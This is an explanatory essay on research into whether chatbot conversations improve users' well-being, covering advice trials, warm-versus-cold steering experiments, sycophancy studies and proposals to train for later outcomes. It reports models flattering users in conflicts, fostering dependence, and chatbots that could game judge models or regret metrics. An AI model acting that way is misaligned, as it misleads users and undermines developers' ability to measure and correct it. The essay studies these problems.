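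An average can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted participants whose answers about depression or anxiety had crossed a clinical threshold. They made up about 6–8% of each group, with no sign of a difference between groups.

People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better later, so the last two rows of the table are weak evidence that following the advice helped. People who followed advice about a hobby gained at least as much as those who followed advice about a personal problem, which supports this doubt. Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about a point higher than those who hadn't, whether it concerned a personal problem or a hobby. A company that asked this question only of users who had followed its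 chatbot's advice would get encouraging answers, but wouldn't know that a conversation about a hobby does just as well.

The 90 questions are a fairly independent test because they mostly came from established questionnaires and nobody chose them for agreeing with chatbot ratings. But they may be too broad. Someone who followed good advice about a sore knee might have less pain and still barely change her overall score, because most of the questions are about other things.

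The trial has other limits. It involved only one conversation, and participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice. Career advice could take longer than three weeks to help. The researchers used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the withdrawn update, and added a filter to remove harmful advice. The trial found that advice was no better than a pleasant chat, but it could not compare either with no chat because every participant had a conversation.

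### Four weeks of daily conversation

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 70B, the same open model that Binz and colleagues turned into Centaur.

The researchers controlled how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship by adding a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity. Multiplying the pattern by a number between −1 and +1 made the chatbot colder or warmer in regular steps. Warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had their own experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

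| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation (0–100) | about +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation (0–100) | about +4 |
| How helpful, whole month (0–100) | +0.2, no clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month (SD) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after the month (SD) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

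A developer who collected ratings after one conversation would strongly prefer a warm chatbot. The preference would be much weaker with ratings from the last week, and the health measures give no clear reason to choose the warm version. Retention could be even more misleading than ratings, because people's wish for AI companionship grew as the chatbot's appeal faded. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more over the month while liking it less. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the changes in ratings.

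The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. After a month, emotional health was slightly worse in the group that discussed personal matters, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11). As in the advice trial, talking to a chatbot about personal matters had no advantage over talking to it about something else.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes another four-week experiment, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Its outcomes included loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Being unable to stop using the chatbot would therefore count as a possible harm, although it would count as a success in a retention test. But the effects may depend on why people use a chatbot, and many turn to one because they are already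 lonely.

This makes it hard to interpret studies that don't assign use at random. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed chatbot users over time and linked sustained companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Knowing the order of events helps, but fading friendships may lead a person both to turn to a chatbot and to become unhappier.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app built to improve well-being, among students at several institutions. Over a semester, students with the app did better on positive feelings than the control group, and their loneliness fell faster. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, whether or not they used it, so the gains can't come only from looking at its keenest users. The benefit seems to have come mainly through positive feelings, with less effect on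 negative ones. Because Flourish was designed for well-being, the result doesn't contradict the finding that general chatbots made little difference.

### Pleasing answers and later regret

The trials with general chatbots found little lasting benefit or harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for a more specific harm by testing how flattery affects people in a quarrel. They first gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was wrong. When readers had voted that the poster was wrong, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

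They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI reply that was either sycophantic or not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy on answers given on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
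|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's responses | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on these quality ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

It is less clear whether those people's lives went worse. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation, and people who say they will apologise don't always do it. An apology may also benefit the other person more than the person apologising. Nobody independently judged who was at fault in participants' own conflicts, so some may have been right to stand firm. Contacting both sides a month later would help settle this.

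In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations for signs of *disempowerment*, their term for when a user's beliefs become less accurate, or her judgements and actions stop reflecting her own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

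To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories. They were well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then feeling that "it wasn't me".

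The method partly guarantees that ratings will appear to catch harm once the user notices it. The classifier could usually recognise such actions only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and people who have just expressed regret are likely to give poor ratings. If the woman with the angry message regretted it the next day and never told the chatbot, her thumbs-up would remain a positive rating. Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

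### Language models as respondents and judges

It takes weeks to follow up real people, so developers may be tempted to let a language model stand in for them. One way is to have the model answer a well-being survey as a particular kind of person would. In this invented example, a model predicts life satisfaction from 0 to 10 for people with and without a chatbot:

| Person | Real average | Simulated average |
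|---|---|---|
| Secure job, no chatbot | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Secure job, chatbot | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Insecure job, no chatbot | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Insecure job, chatbot | 5.8 | 6.2 |

The real and simulated averages have a correlation of 0.98, because the model correctly predicts that people with secure jobs tend to be more satisfied. But it also predicts that the chatbot helps people, when the chatbot harms them. Predicting who is happy accurately therefore doesn't show that a model can predict what would make people happier.

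A model of human behaviour may have learned from human writing the common belief that talking through a problem makes people feel better. If so, a developer who asks it whether a supportive chatbot improves well-being will get that belief back and may mistake it for evidence. Researchers could check the model by having it predict the results of unpublished trials, then comparing the predicted differences between groups with the measured ones. Published trials are a weaker test because the model may have been trained on them.

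Simulated people are more useful for finding dangerous replies. The University of Oxford describes SIM-VAIL, a framework that simulates users with conditions such as depression, mania or psychosis and examines how chatbots respond. It can reveal dangerous replies without putting patients at risk. But simulated patients have no later recovery to measure, so only studies of real patients could show whether better-scoring replies lead to better recoveries.

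The other way is to have a language model judge the conversations, as Luettgau and colleagues did for their safety filter. Clinicians, career coaches and counsellors first graded replies from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Their agreement was only slight to fair (0.11 to 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers excluded the least consistent graders, removed the replies that divided opinion most, and trained a model on the rest. It told safe replies from harmful ones with 96% accuracy in a test that left out the middle grade, and chose the exact grade 70% of the time. The 96% therefore applies to relatively clear cases, and it measures agreement with experts' opinions rather than what happened to people who took the advice.

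Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to judge replies from another. They found that it sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice because one reply included a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained to get favourable verdicts from the judging model could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

If an AI judge learned from human ratings what a good reply looks like, a benchmark that claims to measure well-being with that judge may mostly predict which replies people would rate highly. Researchers could test whether its scores track well-being by choosing two chatbots that the judge scores very differently, randomly assigning people to use one or the other, and measuring their mood, sleep and relationships some weeks later. If users of the higher-scoring chatbot did no better, the score would not be a measure of well-being, even if its criteria sounded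 sensible.

### Training a chatbot for well-being

In August 2026, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues proposed training chatbots to improve users' later well-being, in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. They want providers to offer at least one optional mode for personal matters, trained and tested for how people fare over days, weeks or longer. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding.

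They cite the advice trial as evidence that current chatbots don't serve people well in these matters. The trial shows a lack of benefit, but GPT-4o provided both the advice and the conversations about hobbies, so the trial can't show that training on ratings was the cause.

Their proposal includes three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Features of a single reply that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective.
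- A model that reads part of a conversation and predicts how things will eventually turn out for the user.
- Comparisons of whole conversations according to what users later report, such as whether they felt regret or had a clearer view of their problem.

The first two are surrogates. The third uses later outcomes directly but needs many users to answer follow-up surveys.

Critics may object that such a chatbot would be paternalistic because its developers would decide what counts as a good life. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see brief reasons when the chatbot disagreed with them, and be able to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people. They also decline to commit to one theory of well-being, which is reasonable in an essay but harder in training, where someone must decide how to weigh a calmer evening against a difficult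 conversation that might save a friendship.

Researchers who share the goal can disagree about a single reply. Suppose the woman asks whether she was wrong to shout at her sister, and a coach says yes and tells her to apologise. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that such candour makes people more willing to repair a relationship. But Sharma and colleagues treat a direct answer to a question about the user's values as potentially disempowering, and would prefer the chatbot to help her work out what she thinks. A coach trained on one view could fail a test based on the other.

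Privacy is a more practical problem. To learn how the quarrel turned out, a company would have to contact the woman weeks later and link her answer to an intimate conversation. Anderson and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who agree to it. But people who agree may differ from those who don't, and users harmed by the chatbot may be especially unlikely to reply.

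A chatbot might also learn to score better on the new measure without improving anyone's life. Anderson and colleagues warn about this for current targets such as engagement, and want explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, but their own targets have the same weakness. If developers rewarded low regret, a chatbot could succeed by helping people make good choices or by persuading them that they already had. The sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments made people surer that they were in the right, so it might do well on a regret survey, as might a chatbot that had talked someone into a conspiracy theory. If developers rewarded progress towards goals, a chatbot could score well by encouraging people to set easier ones.

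A developer could check for this by keeping some outcomes out of training. It might train on users' reports of regret and test on sleep, reports from friends, or whether two people who had quarrelled were speaking again. If reported regret fell while none of these improved, the chatbot would probably have changed how people talk about their decisions more than the decisions themselves. The developer would also have to avoid repeatedly using the held-back outcomes to choose between versions of the chatbot, because that would turn them into training targets too.
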